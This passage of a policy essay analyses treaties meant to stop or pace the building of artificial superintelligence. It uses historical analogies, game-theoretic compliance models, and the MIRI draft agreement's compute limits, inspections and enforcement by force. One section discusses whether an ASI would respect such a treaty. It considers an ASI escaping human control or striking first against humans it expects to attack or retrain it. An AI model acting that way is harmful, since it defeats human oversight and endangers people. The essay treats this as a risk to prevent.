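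Pressure had much less effect on weapons. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Preparing for War*, a review of a history of the conventions, explains why they contain no restraints on bombing, including nuclear bombing, or on blockade. The British and American delegations saw these methods as essential to the balance of power against the Soviet Union. When the Soviets tried to outlaw nuclear warfare, the American delegates used their alliances and the conference's procedural rules to stop them.

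In the Geneva negotiations, the great powers seem to have conceded a good deal on prisoners and rebels, but almost nothing on the weapons they thought their security depended on. ASI is much more like the atomic bomb of 1949 than like a prison camp. If those negotiations are a guide, the US and China might accept rules about how they use AI on civilians but still refuse any limit on how powerful it becomes.

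### Joining a treaty and keeping it

Mantilla's study is also about joining treaties rather than complying with them. He told Cambridge Political Affairs, in *Dr Giovanni Mantilla*, that his question became how states "began to accept these rules". Social pressure could lead a government to ratify a treaty but no longer be strong enough to make it comply during a war.

The Korean War, which began less than a year after states adopted the conventions, showed how much the two can differ. The US and North Korea both said they would observe the rules on prisoners, although neither had ratified them. More than a third of the American prisoners died in captivity. The US also departed from the text, though for a good humanitarian reason. It refused to send home Chinese and North Korean prisoners who did not want to go, although the convention calls for the return of prisoners once the fighting ends.

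The best source of more systematic evidence is *Order within Anarchy* (2014) by James Morrow, a political scientist and rational institutionalist. He compares how warring states behaved in the twentieth century on matters such as prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. He found that states complied better when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Joint ratification also strengthened reciprocity, meaning that each side's conduct followed the other's more closely. Violations tended to happen early in a war. Compliance was worse where individual soldiers could break the rules by themselves, as with the treatment of civilians, than on chemical weapons, which soldiers mostly use on orders.

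Morrow's explanation is that a treaty defines what counts as restraint, so each side can recognise a violation and respond to it. This supports the UGPT less than it might appear to, because he is mostly describing a threat to retaliate, which the law makes clearer, and not a wish to be well thought of. It also casts doubt on the American officials' view that the US would go on complying after an enemy's breach. They may have believed this, but keeping to it in a war would be harder than writing it in a memorandum.

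The effect of ratification is also uncertain. States that ratify may be the ones that would have shown restraint anyway, in which case the treaty deserves less of the credit. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco found no evidence in *Covenants without the Sword* (2006) that signatories to the laws of war intentionally killed fewer civilians than non-signatories.

Morrow's findings have mixed implications for ASI. A giant training run needs the approval of a few people at the top of a company or government, which makes it more like using chemical weapons than like mistreating a prisoner, so a government that wanted to comply could probably make its own side comply. But the importance of joint ratification suggests that ratification by forty small countries would add little if the US or China stayed out. The early timing of violations is also worrying, because an early breach that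 led to ASI might leave nobody able to respond.

### From prisoners of war to superintelligence

Carayannis and Draper argue that states would conform provided that the terms are "not too onerous", so that realist objections don't override the commitment. That is a big condition for a treaty on ASI. A state that feeds its prisoners properly spends money but rarely loses a war because of it, whereas a government that gave up ASI while its rival secretly continued might lose its independence, or at least fear that it would.

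Social pressure is also slow. States adopted the Geneva Conventions in August 1949, but the US Senate committee report that preceded American ratification, *Geneva Conventions for the Protection of War Victims*, did not come out until 1955. Britain did not ratify until 1957. Nobody knows how long it will take to build ASI, but if two fairly willing governments took eight years to ratify a treaty on it, the treaty could easily come too late.

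The senators wrote in their report that the work on the conventions would have been worthwhile even if it made the treatment of war's victims only 10 percent less vicious, and Draper applies the same reasoning to the UGPT. This reasoning is clearly right for prisoners, because better treatment for one is a gain whatever happens to the others. But if ten states were tempted to build ASI and the treaty dissuaded nine, the tenth might still gain a decisive advantage or lose control of what it had built. The treaty would have reduced the number of attempts and perhaps delayed ASI, but it would not have reduced the danger by nine-tenths.

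The paper addresses part of this problem when it discusses the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when many actors can each do something risky alone, so that the most reckless or optimistic of them decides for everyone. It suggests that states could manage this by deliberating together, or by deferring to the group's judgement about the facts or about what is right. These remedies could help with a well-meaning government that has underestimated the danger, but they would do little about one that understands the danger and wants the power anyway.

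It is also unclear whose opinion would matter. In 1949 the US was building a group of allies and wanted to look like its natural leader. But Trump has openly rejected international AI governance, and the appeal from Finland and Norway has not visibly changed American policy. Social pressure may still explain some of what the US and China did in the autumn of 2026, since announcing a dialogue makes both look responsible and requires little of them. Conforming instrumentalism would predict roughly this, but giving up ASI would require far more of both states.

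### Outlawing war without an enforcer

Carayannis and Draper say that breaches of the UGPT would be "enforceable under the UN Charter's Article 2". This looks like a mistake. Article 2 sets out the UN's principles, and its fourth paragraph requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against other states, but it sets no penalty for violations. The power to punish a violator lies with the Security Council, where the US and China have vetoes.

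The UGPT would mostly repeat a promise that every UN member has already made, and would send complaints to the body that already fails to enforce it against great powers. Draper acknowledged this in his preprint, where he proposed sanctions followed by UN-approved force and described that as the status quo. The main argument given for a new treaty is that the Charter "does not strongly symbolise peace" and that the UGPT would.

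The UGPT would add something on cyberwar, but probably not much. Draper points out that cyber operations rarely count as armed attacks in international law, even when they do serious economic harm, and that cyberwarfare is "ongoing and rife". A broad definition of cyberwar would put many parties in breach of the treaty on the first day, while a narrow one would let them carry on as before.

Carayannis and Draper expect a state that used ASI in war to face "universal opprobrium." In February 2022, six weeks after their article appeared online, Russia invaded Ukraine and vetoed a Security Council resolution deploring the invasion. The General Assembly then deplored it by 141 votes to 5. The vote helped other governments justify sanctions and arms deliveries, but Russia kept fighting. It is hard to see why opprobrium would stop a state with ASI when near-universal opprobrium did not stop Russia,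 which had none.

States have also made a general promise of peace before. In Paris in August 1928, fifteen countries signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact, which renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and most other states soon joined. The pact had no inspectors, court or penalties. Japan, Italy and Germany were among the original signatories, but Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany invaded Poland in 1939.

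Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, law professors at Yale, defend the pact in *The Internationalists* (2017), though most historians have treated it as a joke. They argue that before 1928 states could lawfully go to war to enforce a claim and gained legal title to what they conquered, and that the pact ended this right. By their count, states made about one conquest every ten months between 1816 and 1928, but only about one every four years after 1948. States also eventually reversed most of the conquests made between 1928 and 1948. Instead of war, countries came to rely on what Hathaway and Shapiro call "outcasting", which means refusing to recognise a violator's gains and shutting it out of the benefits of cooperation.

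They don't claim that the pact did this alone. According to Reviews in History, they admit that the signatories "provided nothing to take the place of war", and credit the lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht with laying the basis of a new order between 1946 and 1949. The legal scholar Gregory Brazeal is not persuaded even by this more careful version. He points out that some of the changes began before the pact, since a 1907 Hague convention had already banned wars to collect debts. He also argues that Hathaway and Shapiro's own figures don't show that 1928 was a turning point. He thinks they fit a simpler explanation, that the Allies won the Second World War, undid the Axis powers' conquests and kept their own.

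Brazeal's objection seems strong, because the pact's effect is hard to separate from those of the Allied victory, nuclear weapons and American power. Even if Hathaway and Shapiro are right that a bare promise helped to change what states regard as normal, the change took about twenty years, a world war and a group of victors willing to impose it. That would be an encouraging precedent for a peace treaty with no deadline, but much less so for a treaty that has to work before someone builds ASI.

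Outcasting also works better against conquest than against ASI. A conqueror usually wants other countries to accept its borders, trade with the territory and invest there, so those countries can hurt it by refusing. A state that built ASI could use it without other countries recognising its ownership.

### Would a superintelligence respect the treaty?

Carayannis and Draper also claim that the UGPT might restrain an ASI directly. They suggest the treaty would show an ASI that peace is a major part of humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. If its government then ordered it to wage war, the ASI might suspect that politicians had corrupted its original values. It might also care about its standing, as the British officials of the 1950s cared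 about Britain's, and want to avoid the stigma of breaking the treaty.

All of this assumes an ASI that already cares about human wishes or approval. Carayannis and Draper accept that an ASI might not share human values, and write that there is probably little hope for much of humanity if it takes a purely realist view of the world. So the treaty could only matter for an ASI that cared enough about people to be open to persuasion, but not enough to reject a war of conquest without a treaty. Such a system may be possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

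Even then, the ASI would learn very little from the treaty. It could learn from the UN Charter, or from much of what people have written, that people prefer peace. It would also know whether the signatories had kept their promises. If they had signed the UGPT and gone on fighting, the ASI might conclude that humans don't take such promises seriously. The treaty's effect on the ASI would therefore depend on whether states comply, which is what is in doubt.

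The comparison with states also fails because an ASI with a decisive advantage might need nothing from anyone. Governments respond to social pressure partly because they need allies and trading partners and expect to live among other states for a long time. Carayannis and Draper propose inviting a young ASI to sign the treaty, so that it would risk global retaliation if it later broke it, but that threat could work only while the ASI was still weak enough to lose.

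The paper's best argument is that an ASI that expected humans to attack it would have a reason to attack first, and a credible promise not to start a war might remove that reason. This could work even if the ASI weren't kind, as long as it preferred safety to a fight it might lose. But the ASI would have to believe the promise, and humans could still switch it off or retrain it without anyone calling that a war. The paper's conclusion that the UGPT is "likely the only social measure" that could sway an ASI's calculations is much too confident, because it rests on an analogy with officials in London and Washington, and the paper reports no test of how any AI system responds to a treaty.

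### Building superintelligence under a peace treaty

The more basic problem is that the UGPT would forbid states from using ASI to wage war but would let them build it. The US and China could both ratify the treaty and keep racing to build ASI, and neither would be in breach until it used ASI to attack someone. If an ASI escaped human control before then, no state would have broken the main treaty.

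Only the companion convention restricts development, and only of weapons. A company that built an ASI for medical research could argue that it had built no weapon, even if the same system could plan a military campaign. Carayannis and Draper give good reasons to distrust this distinction. They expect politicians to divert civilian ASI projects to military ends, and they think that an ASI with almost any ambitious goal would tend to acquire the means to defeat its rivals. If they are right, the convention would allow a project until it became dangerous. The parties could prevent this by treating every ASI as a potential weapon, but the convention would then ban ASI completely.

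The convention also has as many articles as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and its main article closely follows that treaty's. The older treaty has no inspection system, and *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*, an article from April 2026, calls for one. Carayannis and Draper's article describes no inspections for the AI convention either. By contrast, the draft treaty published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says in its preamble that its stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties".

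Under the convention, the great powers would have to give up the cyberweapons they already have and any military use of ASI. That is a large sacrifice, so by the paper's own condition, social pressure should be weakest here. A government could get most of the prestige by ratifying the peace treaty without joining the convention, much as the US and Britain accepted rules on prisoners in 1949 but kept limits on bombing out of the text.

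The main treaty, the UGPT, could even make a ban on ASI harder to enforce. One of its aims is to stop a frightened state from attacking a rival that is about to build ASI. This would reduce the risk of nuclear war, but fear of such an attack is also one of the few things that might deter a great power from building ASI. A government that planned to build ASI first would therefore have a good reason to sign the UGPT and urge its rivals to sign it too.

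## The case that self-interest would keep states in compliance

Fear of an attack may not be the only selfish reason for a state not to pursue ASI. Some scholars accept the realist view that states are selfish but still expect them to keep many of their agreements. These agreements would be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to comply, given what the others will do, even without an outside enforcer.

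There are two main arguments that self-interest could keep states in compliance with a treaty on superintelligence. In the first, based on reciprocity, a state complies because, if it cheated, the other side would later stop cooperating with it. In the second, based on shared danger, a state complies because a race to superintelligence would be bad for it even if it were ahead.

### Reciprocity

Reciprocity matters most in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that the US and China have agreed to a ban, and that the US gets these payoffs each year (China's are the mirror image):

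| | China complies | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| US complies | 3 | 0 |
| US cheats | 5 | 1 |

Cheating gets the US 5 rather than 3 if China complies, and 1 rather than 0 if China cheats, so the US does better by cheating either way. The same is true for China. If they make this choice only once, two selfish states both cheat and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by complying.

Repetition can change this. The political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament with these payoffs, in which each pair of computer programs submitted by researchers played many rounds. The winner, as he recounts in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), was Tit for Tat, a very short program that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. After Axelrod published the result, he held a second tournament with 62 entries, and Tit for Tat won again. Cooperation scored well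 because a program that cheated in one round often did worse in the next.

Robert Keohane, another American political scientist, applied similar reasoning to real institutions in *After Hegemony* (1984). He deliberately assumed that states are rational and selfish, and asked why the rich market economies kept cooperating on trade, money and oil as American dominance declined. He argued that institutions make cheating less attractive. They collect information about who is complying, and they bring the same governments together year after year, so a government that cheats on one deal may lose the next. An agency that monitored an ASI treaty could do the same, although Keohane mostly studied allies, who had much less to fear from each other than the US and China do.

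Rivals can cooperate through reciprocity too. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites. Each side might leave the other's satellites alone because it wants to keep its own.

### How quickly the other side must notice

Axelrod's programs saw each other's last move immediately. Governments may take years to discover cheating, and a state that cheats benefits in the meantime. A simple model shows how long detection can take before cheating becomes the better choice.

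A government's yearly payoff is *T* when it cheats undetected, *R* when both sides comply and *P* when both defect. It values a payoff next year at *δ* times the same payoff this year, so if *δ* is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. In this model, cheating stays hidden for *k* years, and after discovery both sides defect for good.

A state that always complies gets *R* every year, which is worth

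*R* / (1 − *δ*).

A state that cheats gets *T* for *k* years and *P* from then on, which is worth

[*T*(1 − *δ*^*k*) + *P δ*^*k*] / (1 − *δ*).

Cheating does not pay if the value of complying is at least as large as the value of cheating. Cancelling the 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

*δ*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

The left side is how much weight the government gives the years after discovery when it decides whether to cheat. The right side compares the yearly gain from cheating with the yearly loss once the other party finds out.

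With the payoffs in the table, the right side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. If *δ* is 0.9, then *δ*^6 is about 0.53 and *δ*^7 is about 0.48. A state therefore loses by cheating unless the other side takes at least seven years to discover it. The total payoff is 30 for complying, 28.7 for cheating for six years and 30.9 for cheating for seven.

The numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows what the treaty's drafters would have to worry about:

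| Case | *T* | *R* | *P* | *δ* | Longest lag at which cheating does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 6 years |
| Less patient government | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 years |
| Treaty with worse terms for this state | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 years |
| Larger gain from cheating | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 year |
| Harsher punishment | 5 | 3 | −5 | 0.9 | 15 years |

If *T* rises above 21, even discovering the cheating after one year is too late. The last row shows why sanctions might help, since they could leave a cheating state much worse off than if the other side just stopped complying.

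Fearon derives essentially the same condition and finds, consistent with the row on worse terms, that lopsided agreements between equally powerful states are harder to enforce because the state with the worse deal has less to lose. A treaty that froze China well behind the US might therefore need faster detection of violations in China than in the US.

### Patience and hard bargaining

Fearon shows that patience helps governments keep a treaty but doesn't necessarily help them agree on one. They first have to choose an agreement, and there is nearly always more than one that both sides would prefer to none. The US and China might both want a cap on training runs but disagree for years about whether it should preserve the American lead.

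He models the negotiation as a contest of endurance. There are two possible deals, each state prefers a different one, and each holds out hoping the other will give in. Neither gets the benefits of cooperation while they hold out. But if a state expects the treaty to last and cares a lot about the future, better terms are worth a long wait.

In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20 percent more to a state than the worse one, and governments discount the future by 10 percent a year. If neither gives in at once, his formula gives an average delay of one year. If they discount the future by only 2 percent a year, the average delay is five years. With the payoffs used above, the more patient governments could tolerate a detection lag of 34 years instead of six, but they would take five times as long to agree on a text. That delay would be a serious problem for an ASI treaty, because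 both countries could go on building while they negotiated.

Fearon's model also suggests that the delay would be shorter if less depended on the terms. States that expect to cooperate for only a short time have less reason to hold out for a better deal, so a two-year pacing agreement should be easier to negotiate than a permanent ban. But in the final months of a temporary agreement, a state that cheats has little future cooperation to lose, unless both sides expect to renew the agreement.

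He also expects governments that think an agreement is unenforceable to avoid serious bargaining. They might instead discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign a vague agreement, or not negotiate at all. The "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi agreed on in Shenzhen look like a vague agreement of this kind.

### Would the other side still punish?

The condition above assumes that the injured state is both willing and able to respond after it discovers the cheating.

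Economists have studied the problem of willingness in environmental treaties. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce these treaties. One of its two models excludes threats that the parties would later prefer to drop for a new deal. Both models suggest that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. The number of countries matters less for ASI while only the US and China are close to building it, but would matter more if ASI became cheap to build.

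The same reasoning creates a problem even with two countries. If China cheated on a ban, the obvious American response would be to start racing. But if American leaders thought racing was very dangerous, they would be tempted to forgive China and restore the ban, and a Chinese government that expected forgiveness would have less to fear from cheating. A milder penalty might be more believable because the US would be glad to impose it. For example, the treaty could give a cheat a smaller allowance of computing power when it returned to compliance.

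The bigger problem is that other states may be unable to punish whoever builds ASI first. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, point out that standard repeated-game models leave this out, because developing AGI is a one-time event that ends the game. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, models the US and China in a prisoner's dilemma whose outcome is mutual sabotage, and finds that repetition makes the competition worse.

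The best reply is that both countries have something to lose until one of them develops AGI. In a second model by Abraham and colleagues, there is some chance each year that one country will develop it, and until then both collect ordinary yearly returns from their AI industries. Suppose those returns are the 5, 3 and 1 used above, and leave aside any risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that if AGI arrived during a year when one country was cheating, that country's better odds of getting it first would be worth 20. If the other country responded after a year by racing too, the model's formula implies that cheating would leave the first country better off only if the yearly chance of AGI was above about 21 percent. If the better odds were worth 100, the threshold would be about 12 percent.

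Reciprocity can therefore survive even if developing ASI first would end the game, as long as ASI seems fairly distant. It gets weaker as ASI approaches, which is when the treaty would matter most. The model assumes that racing changes who develops AGI first but not when it is developed, which fits a ban badly. A ban that worked would keep the yearly chance of AGI close to zero while both sides complied, so reciprocity would last longer than these figures suggest. But a secret project would raise that chance again without the other side knowing.

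### Shared danger

The argument from shared danger avoids this problem because it does not depend on punishment after discovery. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use it against advocates of a US race to ASI. These advocates usually assume that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that they make racing a terrible idea.

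The argument begins with the risk of war. If ASI could disable China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders would see an American ASI project as a threat to their country's existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the US could finish. The US could avoid this risk if China didn't understand what ASI could do, but then China would not be racing, and the US would have no reason to race either. The US could try to keep the project secret, but one that large would be very hard to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be very close, with no time to spare for safety.

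A state racing to build superintelligence also risks losing control of the system. A decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve extremely quickly, since otherwise rivals would have time to catch up or interfere. But that speed would give researchers less time to work out how to control the system, and a race encourages both countries to move people from safety research to making AI more powerful.

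The last danger is that whoever controlled an ASI capable of overpowering foreign armies could also use it to overpower everyone else at home. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

If racing is this dangerous, then the US and China are not in a prisoner's dilemma. They are in a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. The name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. With Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers, the payoffs to the US are:

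| | China complies | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US complies | 10 | 0 |
| US races | 2 | 1 |

(Their own table swaps the 0 and the 2, but their description of the game requires this order.)

If China complies, the US does best by cheating in the prisoner's dilemma but by complying in the stag hunt, where it gets 10 for complying and 2 for cheating. If China races, the US does best by racing in either game. The stag hunt therefore has two stable outcomes, both countries complying or both racing, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

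This also affects how much trust a treaty needs. If *p* is the chance that China complies, complying is worth 10*p* to the US, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Complying is better if *p* is above about 11 percent. If mutual compliance were worth only 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to be above 50 percent. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, racing would be better for the US whatever the value of *p*.

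Katzke and Futerman conclude that a treaty would need little enforcement and could work with far from perfect verification. They contrast this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders understood the danger, "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough."

This seems to understate how much their argument depends on enforcement. One of their three reasons not to race is that a rival might attack, and the threat of attack is a form of enforcement even if no treaty mentions it. Without it, the case for restraint would rest on the other two reasons, loss of control and domestic politics. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are more explicit about the role of enforcement in *Against racing to AGI*. In their version, both deterrence and the benefits of cooperation raise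 the value of mutual restraint, from 3 to 5, and they describe the resulting game as a stag hunt.

### How dangerous a race has to be

Whether the game is a stag hunt depends on how bad the danger is. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple way to calculate this. Suppose that winning the race safely is worth *W*, that catastrophe costs *D*, and that nothing changes if both sides pause. If the chance of catastrophe is *d*, then building ASI while the other side pauses is worth (1 − *d*)*W* − *dD*. This is negative, so that even a selfish state would rather not cheat, if

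*d* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk of catastrophe is enough to make complying better than cheating. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough, but if it is only equally bad, the risk has to be above 50 percent. As noted in the post, how bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold. A government that dreads a Chinese superintelligence still has no reason to cheat while China is complying, though it has reason to want better evidence of China's compliance.

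*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed model in which one country can be ahead. Racing improves a country's chance of winning but brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe is expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two level countries in a winner-take-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build ASI, the formulas imply that both race if that multiple is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each would pause only if the other did, and above that each would pause whatever the other did.

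A large lead changes this. Suppose that catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, and that the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice. The leader would pause even if the other country raced, but the country behind would race. By cutting corners against a cautious leader, it could raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, which would be worth the risk. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". It is a problem for the simple stag hunt, which treats the US and China as identical. If one country is far behind, a treaty might have to offer it something extra to make compliance worthwhile.

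The "moratorium" in the model is also closer to pacing than to a ban. If both countries pause, one of them still wins and builds ASI safely. Neither country could win that way under a permanent ban, so the model doesn't show that self-interested states would comply with one.

### What leaders would have to believe

All these calculations depend on how much danger leaders perceive. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agree that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race, but warn that leaders may dismiss ASI as science fiction. They also quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

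Katzke and Futerman partly answer this by arguing that a leader who thinks ASI is science fiction has no reason to race for it. But a leader could believe in ASI's power without believing in its danger. A president might trust the engineers who say they can control it and doubt that China would dare to attack. The domestic danger is an even less reliable deterrent, because it threatens a country's citizens and institutions, while the person who would gain the extra power might welcome it. A comment under the LessWrong post makes a similar point about lifespan, since ASI could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

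Even leaders who believe in the danger might race if they distrust each other enough. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the US thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build ASI if the US holds back. The US considers these outcomes equally bad, so if it cares only about national survival, it would build ASI.

The reply is that a treaty could lower the perceived chance of a Chinese project from 20 percent. If inspections convinced the US that the chance was only 5 percent, the same selfish government would stop. This is a good reply, but the inspections might have to be demanding. If American leaders thought their own risk of losing control was only 1 percent, inspectors would have to bring the perceived chance of a Chinese project below 1 percent.

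Expectations alone can also make a race more likely, because in a stag hunt a state that believes its rival is racing has good reason to race too. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear to be racing to ASI, and fear that American talk of a race could start one. Their view of China is open to dispute. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a ban, notes that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap towards ASI with more than $53 billion of investment. But this is a company's plan, not a state programme, and racing against a rival that would have stopped would be a bad mistake.

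Success in safety research, which a pacing agreement is meant to bring about, could weaken the incentive to comply. In the LessWrong model, with catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, the stag hunt would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma if the perceived risk fell from 20 percent to 5 percent. Each country would then have a reason to cheat, even though a 5 percent chance of catastrophe would still be enormous.

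At that point compliance would depend more on reciprocity, and some remaining fear would help sustain it. Suppose fear of losing control reduces the yearly value of secret cheating from 5 to 3.5, with the other payoffs as in the starting case. Cheating still beats complying while it stays hidden, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the longest safe detection lag rises from 6 years to 15. Leaders who were only moderately worried about ASI could therefore keep a treaty that leaders with no such worry would break, provided they could still punish each other for any breach they discovered.

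## Proposals to enforce by sanctions, chip supply and force

Some treaty designers think a treaty on ASI can hold only if it settles in advance how other states may punish a violator and makes sure they are able to do it. Their proposals rely on trade sanctions, control of the computer chips that AI needs, or force.

### A ban that other states may enforce by attack

The most detailed proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It describes a ban that might last for decades, until researchers know how to build ASI safely. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the US and China paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.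 They therefore want the ban to cover every country, including those that never sign.

The agreement would limit the computation used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Systems trained with more of these operations tend to be more capable.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
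|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

The ban on further training of an existing model starts at 10^23 FLOP. These limits are strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times what the agreement would allow. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several other proposals, including one that would ban training outright only above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

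A second rule would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s working at half their maximum speed would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about five months to reach the 10^23 limit on further training. The rule would therefore make it hard to train a large new model on unmonitored chips, but would do less to prevent secret improvements to existing models.

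The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer could train it without telling anyone.

One of the definitions makes enforcement much easier by presuming that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI. Other governments then have to prove only that the training run was too large, not what the developer intended. But a careless university could fall into the same legal category as a secret military programme, although any response would still have to be proportionate.

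### The two-member council

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and at first its only members would be the US and China. An earlier version, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority could order an inspection. Scher and colleagues chose a smaller council because it could act faster and because these two countries have most of the power over AI.

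The smaller council has the same veto problem as the Security Council, with two vetoes instead of five. Its decisions require consensus, including approval of a "challenge inspection", a visit to a suspected site at short notice. China and the US could therefore each block an inspection on its own territory, and each could probably also block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

The draft avoids the problem by letting governments act alone. The US and China would each run their own verification effort, with full access to the agreement's monitoring data. If either found credible evidence of an ASI project, it could respond without the council's permission.

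### From complaint to attack

Most disputes would start with a complaint. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the council approved an inspection, the government would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what Article XII of the draft calls "Protective Actions".

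Protective Actions are attempts to stop a project directly. They include cyber operations, chip seizures and military attacks on AI hardware. A party could take them against another party or a country that had never signed. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

Article XII also requires these attacks to be necessary and proportionate, and forbids using them to annex territory or change a government. The attacker must announce what it is targeting and what would make it stop. In return, the other parties promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression. The council reviews each case afterwards.

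Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement could leave all this unsaid, as similar agreements often do. They give two reasons to spell it out: a threat is more likely to deter states that understand it, and a written rule can restrict when anyone carries out the threat. They also want force to be available against a government that wrongly thinks ASI would be good for it. This is an advantage over relying on shared danger, which restrains only governments that believe in it.

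The legal basis is doubtful, though. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Lawyers already disagree about whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, and a training run is much further from an armed attack than troops gathering at a border. Parties to the agreement would at least have accepted the rule in advance, but a country that never signed would not have, and a treaty can't override the Charter.

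### Leaving the agreement

The MIRI draft is also meant to stop a state from building ASI after lawfully withdrawing. A withdrawing state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still be subject to Protective Actions if it worked towards ASI.

These terms would work well if a state wanted to leave over an unrelated dispute, but a state leaving to build ASI would have strong reason to keep its chips. If it did, other governments would have to decide whether to attack. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice.

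They mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The US and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. Chips could be designed to need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or countries could put their most important AI hardware on the territory of third states, which could confiscate it.

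A kill switch would be much faster than sanctions and much less dangerous than an airstrike. It would also give each country a weapon to use in any other crisis. If the US and China were close to war over Taiwan, for example, each might want to shut down the other's AI first. Neither is likely to accept that risk unless it is already very frightened of ASI.

Scher and colleagues also chose to preserve AI chips so that people could keep using today's systems. This shortens the breakout time, the time a defector needs to reach a decisive capability once it starts. If countries destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, and other states could respond slowly. With the chips still in place, sanctions might take too long to work, which is partly why enforcing the draft requires force.

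### Shutting violators out of the market

Trade restrictions are a gentler form of coercion. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would certify states that meet agreed safety standards. To be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

This rule makes enforcement partly automatic. If a country stopped enforcing the standards, it would lose its certificate, and the certified countries would have to restrict their AI trade with it or risk losing their own certificates. That risk gives governments a reason to impose sanctions, which they are often reluctant to do because they lose business while others get the benefit.

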